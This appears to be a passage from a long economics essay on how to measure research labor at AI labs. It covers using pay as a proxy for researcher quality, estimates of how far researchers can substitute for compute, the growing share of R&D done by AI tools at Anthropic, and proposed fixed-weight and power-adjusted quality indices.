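People also choose when to leave. Some leave because their lab is already falling behind, so its later disappointments may have little to do with their departure. Others wait until they finish a project, as Andrew Tulloch did at Meta, or until their work has become less important, so the lab loses less than it would have a year earlier. Timing can therefore make a departing researcher look either more or less important than they were, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

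Comparing a lab with the researcher's new employer also exaggerates the effect of the move. If a researcher who adds 10 units of research moves to a rival lab, the old lab loses 10 units and the rival gains 10, so the gap between them changes by 20 even if total research in the industry stays the same.

Anthropic is the best case for the importance of a small group. Its seven co-founders came from OpenAI, and by March 2024, when the company was about three years old, it had released Claude 3 Opus, which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. But the founders had also raised billions of dollars and hired hundreds of people, and they knew from their work at OpenAI which methods were promising. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 after they left. Moreover, people choose Anthropic as an example because it succeeded, and a fair test would include every startup that former lab researchers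 have founded.

### How many people lab leaders think matter

Tech executives disagree about how many people can do the most important work. Mark Zuckerberg's figure of "50 or 70" top researchers is at the low end. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that about 150 AI researchers with enough funding could create another OpenAI. Sam Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that some companies were chasing a few famous names, but that many thousands of people, and perhaps far more, could do the work. Like Zuckerberg, both had a reason to make these claims, since Huang sells chips to new labs and Altman was trying to keep his staff.

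Dario Amodei has said that "talent density beats talent mass". In a 2024 interview, he preferred a team of 100 exceptional people to a team of 1,000 that includes 200 exceptional people. If a team's output were the sum of its members' contributions, the larger team would produce more, because it has twice as many exceptional people and 800 others. His preference makes sense only if the 800 slow the others down, for example by introducing errors or making it harder to agree on a direction. If he is right, hiring can reduce a lab's research output, but a measure that gives every employee a positive weight would still rise with each hire.

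Zuckerberg's number also depends on more than differences in ability. At a lab with 1,000 researchers, the best 70 would supply about 15 percent of the summed individual contributions if the gap in taste is 3.7-fold, and about 37 percent if contributions are as unequal as pay. For those 70 to account for most of the research, they would have to improve the work of the other 930, or the lab would have to manage without most of those 930.

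## How do pay figures change estimates of what drives AI progress?

Economists use pay in two ways when they estimate what drives AI progress. They use it as the price of labor in studies of whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and to decide how much weight labor gets in a measure of total research effort. For data up to 2024, correcting pay for researcher quality would probably change the results less than correcting the figures for computing power. Pay is harder to interpret in later years because AI systems now do a large part of the work at leading labs.

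### Can researchers make up for scarce chips?

If AI systems could do research as well as people, a lab could quickly add millions of artificial researchers while its supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. Whether progress would speed up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily labor can replace research compute. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes and more researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, they are complements and the shortage of chips eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, an explosive acceleration would require each advance to make the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

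To estimate σ, they assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research they want to do. When pay rises relative to the price of computing, a lab should use more compute per worker, and the size of that response gives σ:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is headcount, w is average pay and r is the price of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per worker quadruples when σ is 2 but rises by only 41 percent when σ is 0.5. Each lab has its own constant, so permanent differences between labs don't affect the result.

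The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Those ranges give 25 yearly observations, but the regression has 27, so some of the dates are probably wrong.

Whitfill and Wu consider company accounts their most reliable source on pay. DeepMind's accounts list total staff spending for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. Dividing that spending by headcount gives average pay for 13 observations. For the other observations, they looked for a mid-level researcher's salary in job postings, news reports, visa data and salary websites, which all have gaps. They assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total compensation.

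Their figures for compute are rougher still. They set the price at the cost of renting the chips each lab was probably using. They calculated the quantity by dividing estimates of each lab's training compute by three because, according to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

### Two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that the two are strong substitutes. Their alternative estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

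The estimates differ because they measure compute differently. The baseline estimate uses the raw amount of compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs responded by spending a growing share of their money on chips, as we would expect if chips can replace people.

The alternative assumes that researchers must test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, so what matters is how many such experiments a lab can run. That number is the lab's research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. If the newest model takes 100 times as much compute as an older one, but each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Under this assumption, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and labs still spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if they needed both and couldn't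 replace one with the other.

The near-zero result also depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, a fixed ratio means the number of full-size experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate only tests whether, at a given level of training compute, labs had fewer staff when pay was relatively high.

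The true ratio of experiment compute to training compute may be very different from Whitfill and Wu's one to three. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources may define training differently. Epoch AI argues that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip much of the experimentation. If so, the ratio should change as a lab catches up, and the constants in the regression can't correct for that.

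The baseline estimate also varies with the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it doesn't support the view that labor and compute are substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

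### When salary's share of pay changes

The assumption that salary is 40 percent of pay doesn't distort measured pay growth if the true share is constant. If the share was really 25 percent every year, each pay figure would be too low by the same factor, and the lab's constant would absorb the error.

A change in salary's share of total pay does affect the estimate of σ. Suppose that over several years a lab's salaries rise fourfold relative to the price of compute, and its compute per worker rises 16-fold. An analyst who assumes a constant share would calculate a σ of 2 (ln 16 / ln 4). But if salary fell from 40 to 20 percent of total pay over those years, total pay rose eightfold relative to the price of compute, and σ is 1.33 (ln 16 / ln 8).

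Salary's share of total pay seems to have fallen. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a base salary of about $150,000 out of a typical staff cost of $330,000, or 45 percent, which is close to Whitfill and Wu's figure. At OpenAI in 2025, the median salary in visa filings was $310,000 and average stock pay was $1.5 million, so salary was about 17 percent of the total. An analyst who extended the series to 2025 and kept the old assumption of 40 percent would estimate OpenAI's average pay at $775,000 instead of $1.8 million.

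OpenAI's pay figures also change source after 2018, from total staff spending to estimates based on salaries. If salary was consistently 30 percent of pay, the later figures would be a quarter too low while the earlier ones were correct, and the regression would show a drop in pay that never happened.

### What unmeasured quality does to the estimate

Suppose that the average employee does q units of work. Effective labor is then qH, and a unit of work costs w/q. A lab that minimizes costs responds to these quantities, so the relationship becomes:

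ln(K / qH) = σ × ln(w / qr) + constant

Moving every q to the right-hand side gives:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) × ln q + constant

The extra term combines two effects. Better researchers each do more work, so each uses more compute. But they also cost less per unit of work than their pay suggests, so the lab has less reason to replace them with chips. The two effects cancel when σ is 1.

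If an analyst leaves out q and quality rises with pay, the regression attributes part of quality's effect to pay. Let δ be the percentage rise in quality that accompanies a 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute. Then:

estimated σ = σ + (1 − σ) × δ

When δ is between 0 and 1, the estimate is closer to 1 than the true value is. It therefore understates how substitutable labor and compute are if they are substitutes, and how complementary they are if they are complements. When δ equals 1, the estimate is 1 whatever the true value is.

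Rearranging the formula gives the true σ for any assumed δ. In the alternative model, δ has to be a comparison between cases with the same training compute.

| δ | True σ if the estimate is 2.58 | True σ if the estimate is −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (quality falls as relative pay rises) | 2.27 | 0.12 |
| 0 (quality is constant) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 3.11 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.17 | −1.21 |

Adjusting for quality that rises with pay would therefore move the two estimates further apart and make the negative one even less plausible. If rapid hiring lowered average quality instead, the adjustment would bring the estimates slightly closer together and make the negative one positive.

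δ is probably small for the baseline, because most of the rise in relative pay comes from cheaper chips. Cottier and colleagues assume that computing power per dollar improves by about 38 percent a year. If pay grows by 10 percent a year, it rises by 52 percent a year relative to the price of compute. If quality also grows by 7 percent a year, δ is 0.16 and the true σ is 2.9. Unmeasured quality would have to grow by more than 52 percent a year to make complements look like substitutes.

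Pay weights would remove this error only if pay rose because researcher quality rose. Using them in the regression means replacing headcount with payroll divided by a fixed reference wage, and using that wage as the price of labor. If pay rose without any gain in quality, pay weights would push the estimate away from 1, and plain headcount would give the right answer. In the example with 10 percent pay growth, headcount gives an estimate of 2.58 and the pay-weighted count gives 3.05. The true value is between them if quality explains only part of the pay growth.

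That gap of about 0.5 is smaller than the baseline's standard error of 0.66 under Whitfill and Wu's simulation-based method, and much smaller than the drop to 0.89 caused by recalculating compute prices.

If researchers become more productive, a lab may pay them more and give each of them more compute, so pay and compute per researcher would rise together even if neither caused the other. To try to avoid this problem, Whitfill and Wu used the general wage for skilled workers in each lab's area, which affects what the lab must pay but should have little to do with how good its researchers are. The baseline estimate rose to 2.77 and the alternative to 0.13. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty. The method could still fail if local wages and researcher quality both rose over the decade for separate reasons, which is hard to rule out with four labs.

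### Labor's share of research spending

Cunningham and colleagues' formula for research effort weights each input's growth by its share of spending, so it can combine labor and compute without an estimate of σ. The inputs are human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Under this formula, pay matters even if every researcher is equally good, because it determines labor's share of spending.

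Suppose a lab uses $10 billion of research compute a year and has 2,000 researchers. An analyst using salaries from visa filings might value each researcher at $0.4 million, while one who includes stock might use $2 million. The table also assumes that the lab's staff doubles in a year, its compute grows 3.3-fold and the efficiency of its algorithms triples.

| | At $0.4 million each | At $2 million each |
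|---|---|---|
| Total pay | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |
| Labor's share of spending | 7% | 29% |
| Extra research from doubling staff alone | 5% | 22% |
| Growth in research effort over the year | 3.2-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Return to research | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Adding stock to salaries raises measured pay, which gives labor more weight in total effort. Because staff grew more slowly than chips, the estimated growth in total effort falls, and the same gain in efficiency implies a higher return to that effort. In this case, the return rises from just below one to just above it.

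Pay figures don't affect the estimate when staff and compute grow at the same rate, because the weighted average of the two growth rates then doesn't depend on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, compute and efficiency all triple each year, so their return is 1 whatever researchers earn.

They use that return to ask how much AI must improve research before progress accelerates without more staff or chips. Their measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They find that one extra point on the index, about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research effort by 15 percent. With a return of 0.95 instead of 1, the threshold is 16 percent, and with 1.05 it is still about 15 percent.

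Recent gains seem to fall well short of that. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models gained about 16 points. That is a 9 percent gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. So although the choice of pay figure can determine whether the return is above or below one, it has little effect on their conclusion.

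An improvement in staff quality also has less effect in this method than in Tadepalli's method, which uses headcount alone. This method weights the improvement by labor's share, so a 7 percent annual improvement lowers the return of 1.05 in the table to 1.03.

### Earlier estimates of staff costs

Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers account for about a third of training costs. They take this figure from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Cottier and colleagues started with the number of contributors named in each model's technical report. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20 percent of a full-time job on the project, with a range from 5 to 80 percent. They then multiplied the number of contributors by this percentage, the length of the project and pay.

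The pay figures came from Levels.fyi's data on Google software engineers and from AI Paygrades, a website on pay at AI companies. Base salary ranged from $140,000 to $160,000 and stock from $35,000 to $490,000 a year. Including taxes and benefits, the median cost was $330,000 per person.

Staff pay made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs with stock included, and 19 to 33 percent without it. Including stock therefore raised labor's share by about half, even at 2023 pay levels. The highest share, for Gemini Ultra, is probably too high because Google listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

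Cottier and colleagues used the same pay range for all four models, so their staff costs can't show whether researchers became better or more expensive between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. They also warned that the pay figures might be unreliable for young companies such as the early OpenAI, whose stock was hard to value.

Labor's share was similar for those two models, although hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million. The number of contributors also rose, from 25 to 284. Cottier and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the share would stay the same, and both pay and spending on chips have since grown a great deal.

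Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the current balance between spending on compute and labor. The research firm Sacra puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Staff cost $1.7 billion, or 15 percent of the combined total. Much of that compute serves customers and many of the staff work in sales, so labor's share of research spending could be higher or lower.

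Labor's share also depends on how the accounts treat stock. It would have been 27 percent at the upper estimate of $2.8 million per employee a year. Anthropic might book an extra $8 billion of stock expense in the quarter of its listing, which would raise the share to about 50 percent if its other costs stayed the same.

### When AI tools do part of the work

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research labor before 2025. They consider this "very defensible" up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Leaving out 2024 hardly changes their estimates. The assumption would be clearly wrong for 2026.

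Suppose AI tools raise the research output of a lab with 1,000 researchers by 50 percent. The researchers' own abilities don't change, and each earned $1 million before the tools arrived. The effect on a pay-weighted headcount depends on what happens to pay:

| What happens | New average pay | Pay-weighted headcount | Effective human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs compete for people who can direct the tools | $1.5 million | 1,500 | 1,000 |
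| The lab keeps the whole gain | $1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The tools replace some of the researchers' work | $0.8 million | 800 | 1,000 |

A pay-weighted headcount records the tools' contribution as an improvement in the people when pay rises. If pay falls instead, it shows a loss of research labor even though output is growing.

Better AI could plausibly raise or lower researchers' pay. In Tadepalli's model, it reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do, but the lab still needs every task done. The remaining human tasks could then delay the rest of the research, which would make the people who do them more valuable. Pay would fall if AI could do nearly everything a researcher does at a lower price.

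An economist could reasonably use the higher count of 1,500 if they want to know what people and their tools produce together. They must then leave out the AI systems' work as a separate input. Cunningham and colleagues' formula includes the compute that runs those systems, so using it with pay-weighted labor would count the same work twice.

Comparing each researcher's pay with that of an ordinary colleague at the same lab would remove the error if AI tools raised everyone's pay by the same percentage, but they may not. For example, two researchers might each earn $1 million, one because she writes code quickly and the other because he chooses good experiments. If AI takes over the coding, her pay might fall to $0.7 million while his rises to $2 million. Measured by pay, he would then count as almost three of her, although neither researcher's skills have changed.

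Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Claude's role in research as a whole is smaller but growing quickly. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

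Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Having Claude assess its own role is an obvious weakness, but a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss.

The growth in code greatly overstates the growth in research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, analyzed an earlier Anthropic figure, and the discussion of his argument includes an extreme case that shows why. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. A 45-fold increase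 must mean that they now produce far more code for each decision, and the extra code is probably worth much less.

METR's own findings suggest a smaller gain. In November 2026 it found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). An analyst who measured quality by code output would count each engineer as 45 people from 2024, while one who used headcount would count each as one. An estimate based on pay could fall between these two or outside them, depending on who captures the gain.

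It is hard for outsiders to do better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Spending on AI systems that do research could provide a measure of research effort that doesn't depend on anyone's pay. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the share itself. Suppose AI coding went from 0.1 to 10 percent of all research spending, while total spending and prices stayed the same. Using the average of the two shares as the weight, this alone would raise research effort by about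 26 percent in half a year, before subtracting any cuts to other inputs. A headcount would include none of that increase, and a pay-weighted count would reflect it only if researchers' pay also rose.

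## How could a better quality adjustment be built?

When pay is used to measure quality, a raise can make a lab's staff look better even if their ability hasn't changed. Researchers with a generous employer can look better than equally good ones elsewhere, and a tenfold gap in pay may correspond to only a twofold gap in ability. Each of these errors has its own correction, and the results can be tested against evidence other than pay.

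### Hold relative pay at its base-year level

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Employment Cost Index measures how fast labor is getting more expensive. It keeps the mix of jobs fixed and lets pay change, so replacing clerks with managers doesn't count as a pay increase. A quality index for an AI lab needs to keep relative pay fixed instead and let the mix of staff change.

To build one, divide the staff into groups by role and seniority and choose a base year. Each group's weight is its average pay in that year divided by the reference group's. Then add up:

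quality-adjusted labor in year t = Σ (people in the group in year t × the group's base-year weight)

The table shows an invented lab that doubles its staff in a year while pay rises.

| Group | Pay, year 1 | Pay, year 2 | Base-year weight | People, year 1 | People, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineers | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | 1 | 50 | 120 |
| Senior engineers | $0.8 million | $1 million | 2 | 30 | 50 |
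| Senior researchers | $2 million | $4 million | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Quality-adjusted total | | | | 210 | 370 |

Payroll rises by 174 percent, from $84 million to $230 million, and headcount doubles. Quality-adjusted labor rises by only 76 percent, because most of the new hires are junior. Average pay rises by 37 percent, while average quality on this measure falls by 12 percent.

The base year affects the result. With year 2 pay, the weights would be 1, 2 and 8, and quality-adjusted labor would grow by 70 percent instead of 76. An analyst can report both figures, and if they are close, the choice doesn't matter much. For AI labs, using 2024 as the base year keeps the effect of Meta's 2025 recruitment campaign out of the weights. But AI tools have since taken over most coding, so 2024 weights may overvalue people who were paid mainly to write code.

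Fixed weights go out of date in ordinary industries too. The Bureau updates the job mix in its index about every ten years. In the December 2022 update, the share of wage costs going to managers and professionals rose from 43 to 50 percent, a change that had built up over years. An index for an AI lab would probably need new weights every year or two. To avoid a false jump when the weights change, the analyst can calculate the index for that year with both sets of weights and join the two series there.

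A harder problem is that quality can change within a group. In another article on the index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it groups workers by the narrowest job level their employer recognizes, and the median group has only five people. Even in groups this small, average pay depends on who joins and leaves. From 2006 to 2019, average wages grew by 1.1 percent a year in jobs that were adding workers, 2.2 percent in jobs of constant size and 4.6 percent in jobs that were losing workers. According to the Bureau, this happened because new workers earned less than the colleagues they joined, and workers who left had earned less than those who stayed.

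If new senior engineers at a lab are also less experienced than the existing ones, a fixed-weight index overstates the growth of its research labor. But an analyst can't apply a standard correction, because the pattern sometimes reverses. In the year to March 2021, wages grew by 4.4 percent in expanding jobs and 1.8 percent in jobs of constant size. Labs that bid heavily for newcomers could show the same reversal. A lab that promotes people early to stop them leaving will also appear to have gained senior staff.

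### Follow people who change employers

Fixed weights don't help with comparisons between labs, because one lab may simply pay more than another for the same person. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the two causes of high pay using records of over one million French workers at more than 500,000 employers. Their model, without some refinements, is:

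ln(pay of person i in year t) = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| αᵢ | The part of pay that person i takes to any employer |
| ψⱼ | The firm pay premium at employer j, where the person works that year |
| βXᵢₜ | The effect of experience and of general pay growth |
| εᵢₜ | Everything else, including errors in the data |

When someone changes employer, α stays the same, so the change in their pay measures the difference between the two employers' premiums. Suppose engineers who move from Lab A to Lab B typically earn 50 percent more, once the analyst has subtracted the raises of colleagues who stayed. A researcher who earns $3 million at Lab B then counts as 1.33 times (2 / 1.5) a researcher who earns $1.5 million at Lab A, instead of twice.

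*Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024) reviews estimates of these premiums. In the United States and Europe, an employer one standard deviation above the average pays roughly 22 percent more for the same worker. The range may be wider among employers of AI researchers, since academics who moved to industry saw their pay rise about 63 percent within three years.

The method would also help with Chinese labs. If an engineer's pay jumps when they move from Hangzhou to San Francisco, the model would attribute the jump to the employer. However, it could compare the pay premiums at DeepSeek and the American labs only if people had moved between them, either directly or through other employers.

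Even a perfect estimate of α would reflect more than ability. Kline notes that it includes a worker's reputation and bargaining skill, which also carry over to the next job. It would include much of the superstar effect too, if several labs with large computing budgets all want the same person.

### Few moves, and moves for a reason

A lab's estimated premium depends on the people who joined or left it, who may be few. Suppose the true premiums have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, and individual raises vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.4. With four movers per lab, the standard error of each estimated premium is also about 0.2 (0.4 / √4). The variance of the estimated premiums is then 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, twice the true variance. With 100 movers per lab, the variance would be only 4 percent too high.

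Economists call this limited mobility bias. The estimate for any one lab is as likely to be too high as too low, but together the errors make premiums look more varied than they are. An error in a lab's premium also causes an opposite error in the estimated quality of its staff. If an analyst overestimates the premium by 20 percent, the staff look about 17 percent worse than they are (1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83). This makes it seem that high-paying firms don't employ especially good people, even when they do.

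The bias is large in practice. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2020) corrected for it in data from the United States and several European countries. After the correction, firm premiums explained less of the earnings inequality, and high-wage workers were concentrated at high-wage firms, usually strongly. *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) used a different method on Austrian records and found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between workers' and firms' wage levels, where the standard estimate showed none.

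These corrections are less useful for comparing five or six labs. Subtracting the estimated noise gives a better measure of how much premiums vary across thousands of firms, but it doesn't show which lab's premium is wrong. Grouping similar firms also reduces noise, but an analyst who put OpenAI and Anthropic in the same group could no longer compare them.

A second problem is that people change jobs for reasons connected to their pay, and data on more movers would not solve it. The model allows good researchers to prefer high-paying labs, but it assumes that they don't move because one lab values them unusually highly, which is how much of AI recruitment works. If Meta hires the few people whose skills best fit its plans, they will get larger raises than their former colleagues would have received by moving there. The model will then overestimate Meta's pay premium and underestimate the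 quality of its researchers.

Moves in both directions between two labs can be used to test the model. If it is right, people who go from Lab A to Lab B should gain as much in log pay as people going the other way lose. Suppose five researchers gain 60 percent by moving from A to B, and five others gain 30 percent by moving from B to A. The model would average the two and estimate that B pays 11 percent more. But both groups gained, which suggests that they moved to jobs that suited them unusually well.

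Kline suggests giving special attention to people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs or when a workplace closes, since they didn't choose the timing to suit a particular offer. Meta's dismissal of the Virtue AI team is a small example. The team members' pay in their next jobs would be better evidence of Meta's premium than the pay of someone it had fought to hire, provided Meta didn't select them for dismissal based on their ability.

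The model also assumes that an employer raises everyone's pay by the same percentage, which is a problem especially for star researchers. In the earlier example, a tenfold larger compute budget raised Ana's maximum pay about ninefold but left her ordinary colleague's pay unchanged, so no single premium fits both of them. A premium estimated from ordinary engineers who changed labs would leave nearly all of Ana's extra pay in α, as if it were ability.

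### Raise relative pay to a power

A simpler method deals directly with the possibility that pay exaggerates differences in ability. It sets each person's relative quality equal to their relative pay raised to a power:

quality = (pay / reference worker's pay)^p

The total is a simple headcount when p is 0 and a pay-weighted headcount when p is 1. Values in between keep the ranking by pay but shrink the gaps between researchers' weights. Nobody knows which value is right, so the analyst calculates the result for several.

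The table does this for the lab with 90 people at $0.5 million and ten at $5 million. The last two columns show how much measured labor grows if the lab hires ten more people at $5 million or doubles the pay of the existing ten.

| Power | Units of labor | Growth if ten more top researchers join | Growth if top pay doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 110 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 122 | 26% | 11% |
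| 1 | 190 | 53% | 53% |

A lower power only reduces the error from a pay rise. Applying the power to base-year pay would remove it, because every entry in the last column would be zero.

Reporting a range is most useful when a conclusion holds across all of it or changes at a known point. Take Tadepalli's estimate that the return to research is 1.07, which is based on headcount. Suppose the group earning ten times the ordinary salary had also grown from 10 to 12 percent of the labs' staff in a year. The return would be 1.05 with a power of 0.3, 1.03 with 0.5 and 0.97 with 1. It would fall below one only with a power above about 0.74. Readers who think pay greatly exaggerates ability could then accept that the return is above one, and those who trust pay more would know that they disagree because they assume a higher power.

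Evidence on ability can narrow the range, because the power that fits any two people is ln(ability ratio) / ln(pay ratio). The table applies this formula to estimates from earlier studies.

| Evidence on ability | Ability ratio | Pay ratio | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's assumed gap in research taste | 3.7 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, all research skills | 6.25 | 30 | 0.54 |
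| The 1982 survey of US employers | 2 | 1.25 | 3.1 |

Raising the pay ratio to a power of about 0.4 to 0.5 is therefore a reasonable starting point for comparing a lab's top researchers with ordinary ones. This range is rough because the ability ratios are guesses by a few people, and the pay ratio comes from separate Epoch AI estimates that may not describe the same researchers.

The last row is a reason to be cautious about the range, because the right power is above one where employers compress pay. A single power may therefore not fit both the engineers in one salary band and a few stars. No power above zero can correct the ranking either, so an overpaid researcher would still count as better than an underpaid one.

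### Test pay against other evidence

To choose a power with more confidence, an analyst needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the payroll. With such a measure for a few dozen people at one lab, the analyst can regress the logarithm of quality on the logarithm of pay, and the slope estimates the power. Random errors in the quality measure make the slope less precise without biasing it, but random errors in pay, such as a stock grant valued at the wrong date, bias it toward zero.

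Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make if only their number of researchers doubled, if only their compute doubled, and if both doubled. The answers would show whether a lab's pay figures are plausible. At the earlier lab with 2,000 researchers, for example, doubling the staff should add about 5 percent to research if pay means salary alone, and 22 percent if it includes stock. An answer near 20 percent would support including stock in the cost of labor.

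Asking managers about doubling both researchers and compute would help to settle whether researchers can replace compute. Suppose managers expect 20 percent more progress from twice the researchers and 60 percent more from twice the compute. If the two effects multiply, doubling both gives 92 percent more progress (1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92). A much higher answer would mean that the inputs are complements, with each worth more when the lab has plenty of the other. A lower answer would point to substitutes. Whitfill and Wu could not settle this with market data.

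Cunningham and colleagues present the survey as the cheapest of three options. The best but most expensive would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and see what they achieve. Using AI systems in place of some human labor would cost less. All three concern the quantity of labor, so a survey about quality would need a further question, such as how many ordinary researchers a manager would accept for a named senior one. Managers who help set pay may answer with salaries in mind, so the lab should ask them before showing them any pay data.

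Ratings by colleagues avoid some of that circularity, although close colleagues can also guess who earns most. Each person needs several raters because experts often disagree about which research proposal is better. A lab could also compare people's first stock grants with what they published before joining, when their work wasn't yet secret.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible indicators of researchers' performance: goals completed, adjusted for difficulty; contributions to the code; salaries; and compute budgets. Salaries can't be used to test whether pay reflects researcher quality, and compute budgets are a poor test because computing power raises pay. Goals completed and code contributions are more independent of pay, but Chan and colleagues warn that such measures may miss the most important contributions. A researcher may seem unproductive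 for a long time before a breakthrough, and credit for a team's work is hard to divide.

Code output is an especially bad measure when tools are changing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how much more value they were creating with AI. Their answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The two groups differ, and self-reports are unreliable, but asking about value at least allows for the possibility that much of the extra code isn't worth much.

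Controlled tasks are the most independent check. An outside organization could give a test like TasteVal to 50 researchers at one lab, and the lab could supply each person's pay under a code number. Everyone would have the same compute, so a high score could not come from working on a bigger project. However, the test would be a poor measure of research leads who contribute mainly by directing other people.

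### What labs and public records can supply

Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for staff counts by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers, annual research spending, an index of the prices they pay, and compute budgets for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want researchers counted by team, excluding business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. They think this is fairly easy because personnel departments already record roles and salaries.

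Outsiders can assemble some of this already:

| Data | Available to the public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff and staff costs | Anthropic's prospectus, DeepMind's accounts | Regular figures from private labs |
| Staff by role and seniority | LinkedIn profiles, job titles in visa filings | Levels hidden behind "Member of Technical Staff" |
| Pay by role | Base salaries in visa filings | Stock for each role and level |
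| One person's pay at successive employers | Occasional press reports | Linked records that identify the labs |
| Compute's share of research spending | Outside estimates | Separate figures for research and customer use |

These sources are enough to build a crude fixed-weight index, with weights from visa salaries and headcounts from LinkedIn. Anthropic should report its figures more regularly as a listed company, and public companies often disclose how much of their stock expense belongs to research and development. That breakdown would be a large improvement on an average that includes salespeople.

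Public visa data are not enough to follow people between labs, because they don't include workers' names. The Census Bureau records that Akcigit and colleagues used would be suitable, but researchers couldn't name companies in the results. Government researchers could still estimate the labs' pay premiums inside a secure facility and publish an average for a group of AI labs.

Privacy is also an obstacle inside a lab. If a lab publishes the average pay of a level with two people, each can work out what the other earns. Chan and colleagues expect that releasing salaries could bring public criticism and make coworkers uncomfortable. Combining small groups protects people's privacy but hides the pay of the few researchers whose weights matter most. Suppose the ten top earners in the 100-person lab are one person paid $32 million and nine paid $2 million each. Their average is still $5 million,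 but with a power of 0.5 they count as 26 units, while a calculation from the average would give 32.

A lab could avoid this by doing the calculation itself. It would publish its headcount and its total units at powers of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, using base-year pay, and keep the individual figures private. At a company with thousands of staff, these totals would reveal little about anyone's salary. An auditor with access to the payroll could confirm the totals so that outsiders wouldn't have to trust the lab.

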